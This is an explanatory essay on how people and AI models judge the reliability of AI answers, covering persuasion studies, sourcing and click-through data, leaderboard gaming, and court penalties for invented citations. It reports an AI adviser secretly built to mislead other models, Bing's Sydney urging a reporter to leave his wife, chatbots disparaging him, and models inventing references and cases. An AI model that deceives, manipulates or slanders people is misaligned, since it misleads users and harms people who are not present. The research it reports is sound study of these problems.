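Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but that result is less informative. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the two models got only about half the questions right. A reader who expected the models' usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers had such trouble telling which answers were wrong. Developers have since replaced all three models, and the gap may be different for newer ones.

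People are better at spotting false claims when the claims are strange enough. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, showed 99 Polish students a conversation in which an AI assistant gave advice about exercise and mental health. A third of the students read accurate advice. Another third read that exercise "detoxifies the brain" and can completely replace psychotherapy for clinical depression. The rest read that contracting muscles generate electromagnetic fields that realign the nerves. GPT-4 had written all three conversations in the same style, so students could not identify the false ones by how fluent they were.

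| Advice | Credibility (out of 7) | Correlation between humility and credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.3 | −0.04 |
| Moderately false | 3.7 | −0.39 |
| Wildly false | 3.4 | −0.46 |

The students found the accurate advice clearly more credible, which is good evidence that content vigilance can work on AI-written text. But they hardly distinguished between the two false versions, and their willingness to share the conversation did not differ reliably between the groups.

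The last column concerns intellectual humility, the recognition that your own views may be wrong. Students who rated themselves humbler about their health beliefs found the false advice less credible, but not the accurate advice. Rządeczka and colleagues conclude that humility filters out falsehood without making people doubt everything. But with only 33 students in each group, the margins of error around the three correlations overlap, so the difference between true and false advice could be due to chance. The researchers also suggest that humility evolved to protect people from exploitation, but ratings of three conversations can't test that.

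Only 62% of the students recognised that the conversation involved an AI system, and humbler students were no better at this than others. People can apparently judge content without knowing what produced it. But the false health advice was probably easier to spot than a typical chatbot error, such as a wrong dose in an otherwise sensible answer.

Yuan, Allott and Kissine, in *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, have designed an experiment that, unlike these, compares AI with human sources. Participants decide whether general-knowledge statements are true and say how sure they are of their answers. They later see the same statements with conflicting answers from an AI system and a person, and choose which to agree with. Some participants learn that the AI source is more accurate, some that the human source is, and the rest learn nothing about accuracy.

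If people judge sources sensibly, they should give "more accurate" the same weight whether the source is labelled an AI or a person. If they follow the AI less than an equally accurate person, they are prejudiced against machines, and if they follow it more, they defer to machines too readily. Yuan and colleagues plan to test 180 people but have so far reported only the preparatory stage, in which 100 people judged the statements without advice.

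### How often do users question an answer?

Researchers ask volunteers in an experiment to assess every answer, but an ordinary user can carry on without doing so. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 exchanges from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to release for research. In 368,644 of these, a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users questioned the answer in 28.7% of those replies, either by asking for support ("Are you sure?") or by disputing it.

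Users questioned answers far more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned more than 70% of answers. Conversations that began with a technical problem were in this tenth more often (14%) than those that began with a writing task (5%). One likely reason is that users notice an error more quickly when it stops code from running than when it is a false statement in an essay.

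The wording of answers had little effect on whether users questioned them. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the odds that a user would ask for support rather than accept it were about 10% higher, and the odds of disputing it were about 4% higher. Uncertain wording had a clearer effect in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, where readers had to estimate the chance that each answer was correct.

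Whether a rate of 28.7% is high or low depends on how many of the answers were wrong. If nearly all were right, users may have questioned too many. Biswas and Lin also could not see whether users had looked something up elsewhere, so someone who silently checked an answer and found it correct would count as having accepted it without checking. Asking the same system "Are you sure?" counts as checking, but Kubsch considers that kind of check worthless unless the user judges the reply. An AI model sorted the users' messages, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its "questioning" labels.

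### Do children use a machine's record?

Sixteen-month-old infants showed no surprise when a loudspeaker gave an object the wrong name, but older children seem to expect accuracy from machines. According to *Does your robot know?* (2021), studies have found that children consider a robot's past performance when deciding whether to trust it, as they do with people. How someone introduces the robot also affects their trust.

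Results are less consistent when children choose between a robot and a person. *A race to belief* (2025) cites two such experiments. In one, younger children trusted an inaccurate human more than an inaccurate robot, but older children did not. In the other, children trusted a reliable robot over a reliable human. Young children may therefore forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's, but they don't always prefer the person.

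These experiments are a favourable test because children can use a speaker's record only if they know which answers were wrong, and researchers usually arrange this by asking about familiar things. A child who asks a chatbot about something unfamiliar may never find out that its answer was false. Children can also trust robots too much. *Does your robot know?* describes a child who said that they didn't trust the robot, but also that "if the robot says so, it must be true".

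Children may also judge a machine's trustworthiness by something other than its accuracy. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children built chatbots and judged one another's. Some based their trust on whether a chatbot fulfilled its purpose rather than whether its answers were correct. Middle-school pupils trusted their chatbots more than the quality of the designs justified, while high-school pupils' trust was more conditional. The two age groups had different lessons and settings, so age may not explain the difference.

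Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas describe a 2022 study by Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, which found that older children increasingly trusted voice assistants for facts and people for personal information. The division is sensible, but it wasn't linked to how capable the children thought each source was. They may have learned which source to ask without learning how to tell when a source is wrong.

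### When is persuasion a failure of vigilance?

Adults can change their minds considerably after talking to a chatbot. In a study of 76,977 people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instructed 19 language models to argue for assigned positions on 707 British political issues. The most effective of eight strategies was to offer facts and evidence, which moved people's opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual never added more than 1 point.

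Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. We would expect this pattern if listeners respond to the amount of evidence but can't check its quality.

This study compared AI models and methods with one another, not with people, although Maynard cites it as showing that AI messages persuade better than human ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did compare AI with people, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their human persuaders included amateurs, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The best could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions on British policy, compared with a non-political chat.

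| Persuader | Average change (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best volunteers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they wrote. They replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller with people who knew more about the issue, which fits Kubsch's view of prior knowledge.

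In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Human canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI system raised it by about 21 pence. These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, 1.9 points of the AI effect remained, and the human effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

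These figures don't by themselves show that vigilance failed. Vigilance is meant to let good information in as well as keep bad information out, and someone who hears good evidence against his opinion ought to change it. If a chatbot makes 37 claims, 30 true and 7 false, and each moves a listener by 0.3 points, he will shift by 11.1 points. If he had spotted and ignored every false claim, he would still have shifted by 9. A large change of mind is therefore compatible with excellent vigilance, and a listener who doesn't change his mind might be stubborn rather than vigilant.

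The results are worse on a better test, which is whether true claims persuade people more than false ones. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

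This is the strongest evidence here that vigilance fails, but it isn't specific to AI. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the weak correlation across human and AI persuaders combined, and they didn't tell listeners which kind they were talking to. A listener may also have noticed a false claim and taken it for an honest error. The researchers checked the claims with an automated system, which will have made some mistakes, and these would make a real correlation look weaker.

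True claims can also mislead if someone selects only those that favour one side, as true gossip can if it comes only from people with complaints. A listener who knows a speaker has to defend a position can allow for this. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, but such a label doesn't reveal that someone told the system which side to take. A more useful warning would name whoever gave the instruction.

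## Can users see where an AI answer came from and how reliable the system has been?

Users seldom know where a chatbot's claims come from. A neighbour who repeats a rumour heard it from somebody, and you can ask her who, though she may not remember. When a language model answers from its training, there is often no particular person the claim came from.

During training, a program runs a huge amount of text through the model and slightly adjusts the model's numbers, called parameters, after each portion so that the model predicts the next words better. Thousands of documents mention that water boils at 100°C at sea level, and each one changes many of the same parameters. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) call what the model learns this way "parametric knowledge", because it is stored in the parameters rather than in a file of documents.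 In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which searches the training text of the institute's own models for passages that match an answer word for word. But a match doesn't show that the answer came from that passage, and most companies don't publish their training text.

Asking the model for its source doesn't solve the problem, because it generates references in the same way as the rest of the answer, and they may look right but not exist. Kubsch cites a 2026 check of research proposals that a leading model had drafted without consulting the literature. In those proposals, 44.5% of the references were invented. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an American case that Biswas and Lin mention, lawyers submitted court decisions that an AI system had made up. The court sanctioned the lawyers, who, unlike the AI system, had some standing to lose.

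### What changes when the system searches?

Many chatbots can now search the web. They send a query to a search engine, add text from some of the pages it finds to the user's question, and write an answer with links. If a link works and the page supports the claim, the user can trace the claim to a person or organisation that could be blamed for it.

One of these conditions often fails. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. According to DW, a German broadcaster that took part, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sourcing and 20% had major factual errors.

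Gemini did much worse than the other three assistants, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. In a press release, the EBU (2025) attributed this largely to poor sourcing. The others averaged about 35%, if the journalists assessed the same number of answers from each assistant. The results were somewhat better than in an earlier BBC test.

An answer with a sourcing problem can still be true, but a user would struggle to confirm it. The EBU's companion toolkit lists several such problems, including invented links, sources that are hard to open and check, and credit given to the wrong outlet for a syndicated story. The broadcasters that tested the AI assistants compete with them for an audience, so they have a reason to judge harshly. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

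Older conversations contain even less that a user could follow up. In the records that Biswas and Lin examined, 31.9% of answers that users replied to mentioned research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The true share with links was probably higher, because some records may have lost their links. Many of the conversations also date from before chatbots routinely searched the web. Still, an answer that only says "experts say", without a link, gives users little to check.

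Even a working link doesn't show why the system chose that page. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a study in which the British think tank IPPR examined more than 2,500 links that four AI tools gave in response to 100 news queries. The BBC supplied 41% of the news links in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, but none in ChatGPT or Gemini, which cited the *Guardian* most. The BBC tries to block some companies' software from collecting its pages, and the *Guardian* has a paid agreement with OpenAI. IPPR did not show that the agreement affects which pages ChatGPT cites, but a user who saw only the links would not know the agreement existed.

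### Do users open the sources?

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used an app that recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 18% produced an AI summary. Most summaries cited at least three sources, but people clicked a cited link in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one.

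Some of the difference between 8% and 15% may come from the kind of search, since long queries and questions produced summaries more often. The 1% could be slightly too low, because Pew repeated the searches in April to see what the summaries cited and collected at most three links from each. But even if it missed half of the clicks, the true figure would be only 2%.

People report opening links much more often than this. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of those who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links. If a third of users clicked at least half the time and searched as much as everyone else, their clicks alone would show up in at least 16% of visits. The surveys covered different countries, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Some people probably overestimate how often they click because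 they forget the times they didn't.

Other surveys have the same weakness. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Press Gazette reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news claim to do so always or often. Only 9% of people in the countries surveyed use chatbots for news, so that 42% is about 4% of all people in those countries. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that chatbot users who click are more likely than users of search engines or social media to want to verify the news or find out about its source. A small group may therefore be quite vigilant.

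Most people seem to use AI to save effort, and opening the sources would use up some of the time they save. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 64% gave speed and ease as a main reason for using AI, while 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Yet 75% of those who used it for factual questions trusted the answers. Links may add to this trust even when nobody opens them. Biswas and Lin cite research in which citations made people trust answers more, although the citations supported the answers only weakly.

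### Do people remember that an idea came from an AI?

A user who later learns that a claim was false has to remember that it came from a chatbot, and preferably which one. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Zindulka and colleagues asked 184 people to come up with ideas and develop them in writing, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, people were worse at identifying the source of ideas and texts if they had used the chatbot. They did worst when they had shared the work with it, for example by developing the chatbot's idea themselves.

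This fits how people work out sources from memory, since someone who has worked on an idea will remember the work. But the experiment tested whether people could tell the chatbot's contributions from their own, not whether they would confuse a chatbot's factual claim with something from a newspaper, or one chatbot with another.

Saved conversations can make up for some of this forgetting. A user can search old chats for a claim, which he can't do with a spoken conversation, and Moffatt's screenshot gave him a similar record of what the airline's chatbot had said. An AI summary above search results is easier to lose, because most users don't keep a copy and the same search may produce a different summary the next day.

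### When the model judges the sources

An AI system that searches on a user's behalf also selects which pages to rely on. The user has then delegated source vigilance to the system, much as a minister delegates it to an assistant who reads and summarises reports.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models allow for a speaker's motives. They compared language models with people and with a mathematical model of a sensible listener. In the mathematical model, a speaker chooses what to recommend according to

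λ × (the listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (the speaker's gain)

where λ (lambda) is her benevolence, from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bad investment would lose the listener 5 and earn the speaker a commission of 3. For a friend with a λ of 0.8, the sum is −4 + 0.6 = −3.4, so she would not recommend it. For a salesman with a λ of 0.2, it is −1 + 2.4 = 1.4, so he would. A sensible listener therefore learns something from the friend's recommendation and very little from the salesman's.

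Language models made this distinction well in simple cases. Each read recommendations about finance, property or medicine from speakers who differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they stood to gain. Ordinary models' judgements correlated with people's at above 0.9 and with the ideal listener's at above 0.78. "Reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, matched the ideal listener less well, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.72.

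The models did much worse with real advertising. When they judged products from 300 sponsored segments in YouTube videos, the correlation with the ideal listener fell below 0.2. The segments contained a lot of other material, and the models seem to have focused too little on who was speaking and who was paying. Instructions to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives improved their judgements considerably, but a user who asks a chatbot which product to buy may not think to add them.

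Evidence that looks rigorous can also mislead a model. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company had kept. One source backed its figure with statistics that could not be right. For example, it reported a survey of 2,400 customers with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points. For a sample of that size and a share of about 75%, the margin should be about 1.7 points.

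Pradhan and Goley measured how far a dissenting source pulled the model's estimate away from the average of the other sources. A pull of 0 means the source had no effect, and 1 means the model adopted the source's figure. In one case the other sources suggested about 82% and the dissenting analyst claimed 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the analyst's margin was suspiciously small, but still estimated 52% to 55%, a pull of between 0.8 and 0.9.

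The table's first column of figures shows how often each model identified the impossible margin when asked to review only that claim. The other columns show how much a source influenced the models when no other source agreed with it.

| Model | Found the flaw in isolation | Pull with valid statistics | Pull with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
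| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 32B | 95% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 97% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Overall, impossible statistics increased a message's influence on the models about 74% as much as valid ones did, compared with a description of the method alone. Technical jargon from the wrong field, however, had hardly any influence. The models seem to have responded to whether a message read like competent analysis. In Qwen and OLMo, whose internal activity outsiders can examine, signals that separated valid from impossible numbers were clear when the claim stood alone and almost disappeared when it was part of the thread.

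The contrast between detecting a flaw and acting on it is less clear than it appears in the table. In a marketing scenario with a subtler statistical error, no model found the flaw more than 23% of the time, even in isolation. The models also criticised valid claims when asked to review them, although the researchers counted only criticism that named the actual flaw.

Pradhan and Goley also told the models exactly which statistical checks to make, and concluded that this made them generally more sceptical rather than better at judging. That fits most of the models but seems less true of GPT-5.4, whose trust fell by 0.22 for the impossible statistics and by only 0.04 for the valid ones. The instructions were also unrealistic, because nobody knows in advance what a source will have faked.

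Newer models have a similar weakness when they act for a user. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models 24 tasks based on real websites, sales listings and software faults. The models succeeded about 71% of the time alone, about 31% with advice from another AI system that was secretly trying to mislead them, and about 91% with honest advice. Yet when the researchers asked the models to rate the advised actions, they generally gave harmful ones negative ratings and helpful ones positive ratings.

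Robinson and colleagues then built a program that asks for this rating every time and uses it to keep a running estimate of the adviser's worth. Models using the program did about as well under malicious advice as they had alone, and kept most of the benefit of honest advice. The study used few tasks. Its deceptive adviser also always knew the right answer, so ordinary web pages may mislead models less often. Still, the result suggests that developers could improve delegated vigilance by making a model judge each source before using it. Users who see only the finished answer can't tell whether the model has done this.

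### How long would it take to learn a system's record?

Someone who can't judge a particular answer might still rely on the speaker's track record. For a friend or a doctor, that can include years of experience with them and what other people say. A chatbot's record is harder to see because its conversations are private. It may also answer the same question differently for different users, depending on how they phrase it, what they said earlier, and chance. Kubsch writes that "no reader sees" a system's true reliability.

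Suppose that a user gets 40 answers a week and checks one in twenty, and that 3% of answers are false. Two checks a week will find a false answer about once every 17 weeks on average (2 × 0.03 = 0.06 per week). In a year, the user will receive about 62 false answers and discover about three of them. If the checks miss half of the errors, finding one takes about eight months.

Comparing two systems takes far longer. Suppose that one gives false answers 2% of the time and the other 4%, so that switching would halve the number of falsehoods he hears. By the usual statistical standard (a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and an 80% chance of seeing one of this size), the number of answers he has to check from each system is

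n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.03 × 0.97) + 0.84 × √(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96)]² ÷ 0.02²

or about 1,140. At two checks a week, that takes about eleven years, even if he puts 40 questions a week to each system. If he divides 40 questions between them, it takes 22.

Few versions of a chatbot last that long. If the company replaces each one after six months, he will have checked 52 answers from each system and can expect to find one falsehood from the better system and two from the worse. There is a 12% chance that he will find none from the worse one, and a 38% chance that the better one will look no better. He may still learn something about the new version from his experience of the old one, but he doesn't know how much. Even without a new version, the sources that an AI tool cites "can change overnight", according to the IPPR study.

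A user doesn't need this much evidence to notice a very bad system. If a third of its answers were false, a user who checked two a week would find an error about every ten days. Users may learn more by checking answers that seem doubtful, but the error rate among those will overstate the system's overall error rate. Personal experience can therefore warn people off a terrible chatbot, but it gives them almost no way to reward a good one for being slightly more accurate than its rivals.

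If 1,000 users of each system pooled their two checks a week, they would have 1,140 checks for each system in just four days. They would need to record the system's version and include correct answers as well as false ones. If they shared only complaints, they would mislead one another, as people do when they gossip to vent. For example, if one system made errors half as often as another but had ten times as many users, it would attract five times as many complaints.

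To compare systems fairly by their users' reports, the users would also have to ask questions of similar difficulty. A system that lawyers use for obscure cases may look worse than one that schoolchildren use for capital cities, even if it answers both kinds of question better. If 500 people report the same false answer to the same question, they have found only one error. Public tests avoid some of these problems by asking every system the same questions.

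### Who gets the blame?

A user who catches a falsehood may not hold it against the system responsible. In a 2023 paper, Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung reported 13 experiments in which 3,724 people read about mistakes by algorithms or human officials in areas such as government benefits. People generalized from one algorithm's mistake to other algorithms more than from one official's mistake to other officials, a tendency the researchers call "algorithmic transference". They found that people see AI systems as more alike than humans are, and so treat one system's failure as information about the rest.

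Later work partly supports this. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis described to participants immoral behaviour by an AI or a human assistant. In the first experiment, with 720 people, the behaviour damaged opinions of all chatbots about as much as opinions of all human assistants. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and people still thought worse of AIs in general but no longer of humans in general. Naming a chatbot may therefore do little to keep its bad reputation from spreading to other AIs.

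It is partly reasonable to judge one AI system by another's mistakes. Many language models learn from overlapping text by similar methods, so a mistake by one is some evidence that another would make it too. Participants in these experiments read about systems they had never used. Someone who uses two chatbots every day may find it easier to tell them apart, although, judging by the arithmetic, they would probably have discovered very few errors to go on.

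A company has less reason to be more accurate than its rivals if they share the blame for its errors. Suppose five equally large companies each produce 100 discovered falsehoods a year, and each falsehood costs somebody 10 in lost business. If users blame the system responsible, each company loses 1,000, and one that halves its errors saves 500. If users blame AI in general, the companies split the total loss of 5,000 equally. A company that halves its errors then reduces the total to 4,500 and its own share to 900, so it saves only 100, and each of its four rivals saves 100 without doing anything.

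Someone who blames one chatbot can reward a more accurate competitor by switching to it. If he blames all chatbots, he may go back to books or ordinary search results, and even the most accurate company loses a customer.

A dominant company has more reason to act, since it bears most of the shared loss. If it had 60% of the users and produced 60% of the errors, halving its errors would cut its loss by 30%, rather than 10%. Shared blame also gives every company a reason to want its rivals to be accurate and to support common standards for accuracy. But a company that expects to share the blame for its rivals' errors gains less from exceeding those standards, especially if its users can't see that it has.

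## What takes the place of gossip and punishment for AI systems?

A user who checks two answers a week can't learn much about a chatbot before the company replaces it, but an organisation can check thousands. Sperber and colleagues point out that institutions can exercise vigilance too. Doctors and accountants have to satisfy more qualified people to earn their certificates, and anyone who falsely claims to have one risks a penalty. A patient who knows nothing about a surgeon can therefore rely on the examiners' judgment. In court, each side questions the other's witnesses, and scientists review one another's papers before journals publish them.

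Institutions have their own weaknesses. Reviewers should judge a paper by its content, but the author's reputation often sways them. Some institutions exist to protect an authority or a doctrine rather than to find out what is true. *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models* (Moldoveanu and Baum, 2026) argues that speakers also exploit the trust that certificates and chains of testimony create.

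To replace gossip and punishment, institutions have to discover that an answer was false, name whoever is responsible, warn other people who might rely on the same source, and impose a penalty.

### How does news of a false answer spread?

Several channels already carry information about AI systems' mistakes.

| Channel | Who discovers the falsehood | Who gets the bad name | Who mostly hears |
|---|---|---|---|
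| Incident database | Usually a court or journalist, whose report the database collects | Often the user rather than the product | Researchers and officials |
| Press and social media | Users and reporters | The product and its company | The public, for a few days |
| System card | The company that made the model | Its own model | Specialists |
| Outside evaluation | Independent testers | The model they tested | Specialists, companies and governments |
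| Public leaderboard | Volunteers who compare answers | Any model with a low score | Developers, journalists and buyers |

Incident databases depend on somebody else noticing the falsehood first. *Generative AI Hallucinations Undermine Legal Proceedings* (2024), an entry in the OECD's international incident monitor, draws on a news article about invented court decisions in real cases. The entry's AI-written summary names no product or company, so it can't help anyone choose a chatbot.

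The French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains a more detailed list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It leaves out the unknown number of fake citations that no court noticed. In October 2026, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which only 117 named the AI tool. People can therefore learn much more from the list about careless lawyers than about unreliable chatbots.

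A system card is a report that a company publishes about a new model and how it performed in tests. The company can test the model thoroughly before anyone uses it, but it chooses the tests and judges the results itself. Outside evaluators have less reason to be lenient. But if they publish their questions, companies can train models on the answers, and if they don't, other people can't check the test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who hide some or all of their methods.

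### Can a leaderboard serve as a reputation?

On Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard, anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A formula turns the votes into scores, which pool the experience of far more people than any one user could hear from. Because the models are unnamed, a company's fame can't sway voters. But they vote for the answer they prefer, which may be a confident falsehood they didn't check.

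Companies can also influence the scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million of these contests, covering 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the organisers had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

When a company tests several versions of an AI system and chooses the best result, its score rises even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose luck gives the scores a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of 27 scores will then be about 20 points too high, while a company that enters only one version will gain nothing. A person could gain a similar advantage by living in 27 towns under different names and keeping the name that people liked best.

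Some companies also had more Arena data to train on. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from the contests, while 83 models that anyone can download received about 30% in total. Singh and colleagues found that raising the proportion of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. A high score may therefore mean that a model is good at the kind of question Arena users ask, rather than better in general.

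Singh and colleagues wanted the organisers to publish every score permanently and limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time per company. They also wanted the organisers to show models to voters more evenly, apply the same removal rules to every model, and list every removal. The organisers had quietly removed 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Several of the researchers have an interest in the outcome because they work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. But they also launched private versions themselves to measure the advantage of private testing.

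The organisers responded in 2025 by agreeing to work on fairer sampling, but they refused to publish scores for unreleased models, arguing that the public couldn't use those models. In April of that year, they had already promised to tighten their rules after Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry turned out to differ from the version Meta had released. Fairer sampling would help smaller companies but wouldn't stop a large one from hiding its worse scores.

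### When the gossip comes from a chatbot

AI systems can also damage people's reputations. Krueger and Osler (2025) argue in *AI Gossip* that chatbots gossip when they make unflattering claims about an absent person that go beyond common knowledge.

The main example is Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter. In 2023 he described a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft then restricted the chatbot. Later, friends and readers sent Roose screenshots of hostile comments about him from other companies' chatbots. Google's Gemini accused him of sensationalism, and Meta's Llama 3 ended a long complaint with "I hate Kevin Roose".

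AI researchers think the newer models had probably trained on online discussions of the Sydney episode. Krueger and Osler believe the chatbots added the accusations themselves, because as far as they know nobody else had made them. That is hard to confirm because so many people had written about Roose online. Either way, the accusations could have harmed him, for example if an employer had asked a chatbot about him. He knew about the comments only because people told him.

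Krueger and Osler call gossip that passes between chatbots "feral". If a person tells an absurd story about a colleague, her listener may object that even he wouldn't do such a thing, and may start to doubt other things she has said. One model's output can become part of another's training text without any such listener. Developers can filter the text, but they don't know most of the people it mentions.

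The formula for honest gossip from Wu, Számadó and colleagues shows another difference. A human gossiper has a stake in what happens to the receiver (r) and the target (t). If a chatbot has no stake in either, both r and t are zero, and so is the sum, whether the gossip is true or false. Such a chatbot has no motive to slander the target, but it also wouldn't regret misleading the receiver and has no reason to fear that the target will find out.

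People with such motives can still use a chatbot. Krueger and Osler warn that someone could feed it a rumour and let it tell others. The rumour may then reach many more people than its author could have told, and none of them will know whom to blame.

### Penalties for people who repeat a falsehood

So far, most recorded penalties have fallen on people who repeat what an AI system has told them. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. People without a lawyer account for 64% of the entries in the British collection described in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), which includes suspected as well as confirmed cases.

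A court is a good place to catch an invented citation because the other side wants to discredit the argument, anyone with a legal database can look up the case, and the lawyer has signed the document. People still miss some. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) describes an American appeal in which a lawyer cited two cases that didn't exist. The judges criticised that lawyer and, less severely, the opposing lawyers for failing to notice.

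The penalties vary widely. Of the 587 American entries that Vaquill counted, 116 included a professional sanction and 158 included an order to pay. The median order was for $3,000 and the largest was for $110,204.38. In Canada, Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that 77% of 250 proceedings ended in a warning or no recorded sanction.

National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes one of the harsher outcomes, in a New York trademark case. Fourteen of the 60 cases in one of the defence lawyer's briefs did not exist, and he cited more invented cases while the court was deciding whether to penalise him. The judge gave a default judgment against his client, who therefore lost the case because of citations the lawyer had never checked. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59.

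The usual penalty may be too small to deter a lawyer who cares only about money. Nobody knows how many fake citations escape notice, but suppose, for illustration, that courts notice one in ten briefs that contain them. If about 27% of the lawyers caught have to pay, as in Vaquill's count, a lawyer who files such a brief has a 2.7% chance of paying. At the median penalty of $3,000, the expected loss is about $80, which may be less than the value of the time needed to check the citations. The few very large penalties would raise the average, and a lawyer also risks clients reading about the case.

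Courts can distinguish honest error from deceit better than the crude check that Mercier defended. In the appeal with two invented cases, the judges let the lawyer off with an admonishment because the errors were unintentional, he was sorry, and the legal point was not in dispute. Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer who found the false citations before a hearing, didn't tell the court, and then blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, but had to serve only 90 days. Lower penalties for people who own up give them a reason to correct a falsehood before it spreads.

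People in other jobs can also be punished for repeating what a chatbot made up. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that the journalist Benj Edwards lost his job for publishing quotations that an AI system had invented.

### Do these penalties reduce false citations?

The number of cases kept growing after the early penalties. The court in *Mata v. Avianca* fined the lawyers $5,000 in June 2023, and the story was widely known. By Vaquill's count, American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October. Fortune (2026) reports that cases of all kinds rose from two or three a month to about five a day within a year. The rise doesn't prove that penalties had no effect, because more people were using AI and Charlotin was looking for cases.

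Some people aren't deterred even when a court is already watching them. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to cite another invented case, then cited one in the next sentence. In a case described in National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out*, the plaintiff's argument against sanctions for AI-generated filings contained invented citations. But lawyers who stop after one warning don't make the news, so these stories are weak evidence of how most lawyers respond.

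The number of cases may now be falling. Robert reports that Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and, by late November, 117 in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI tools rather than to penalties.

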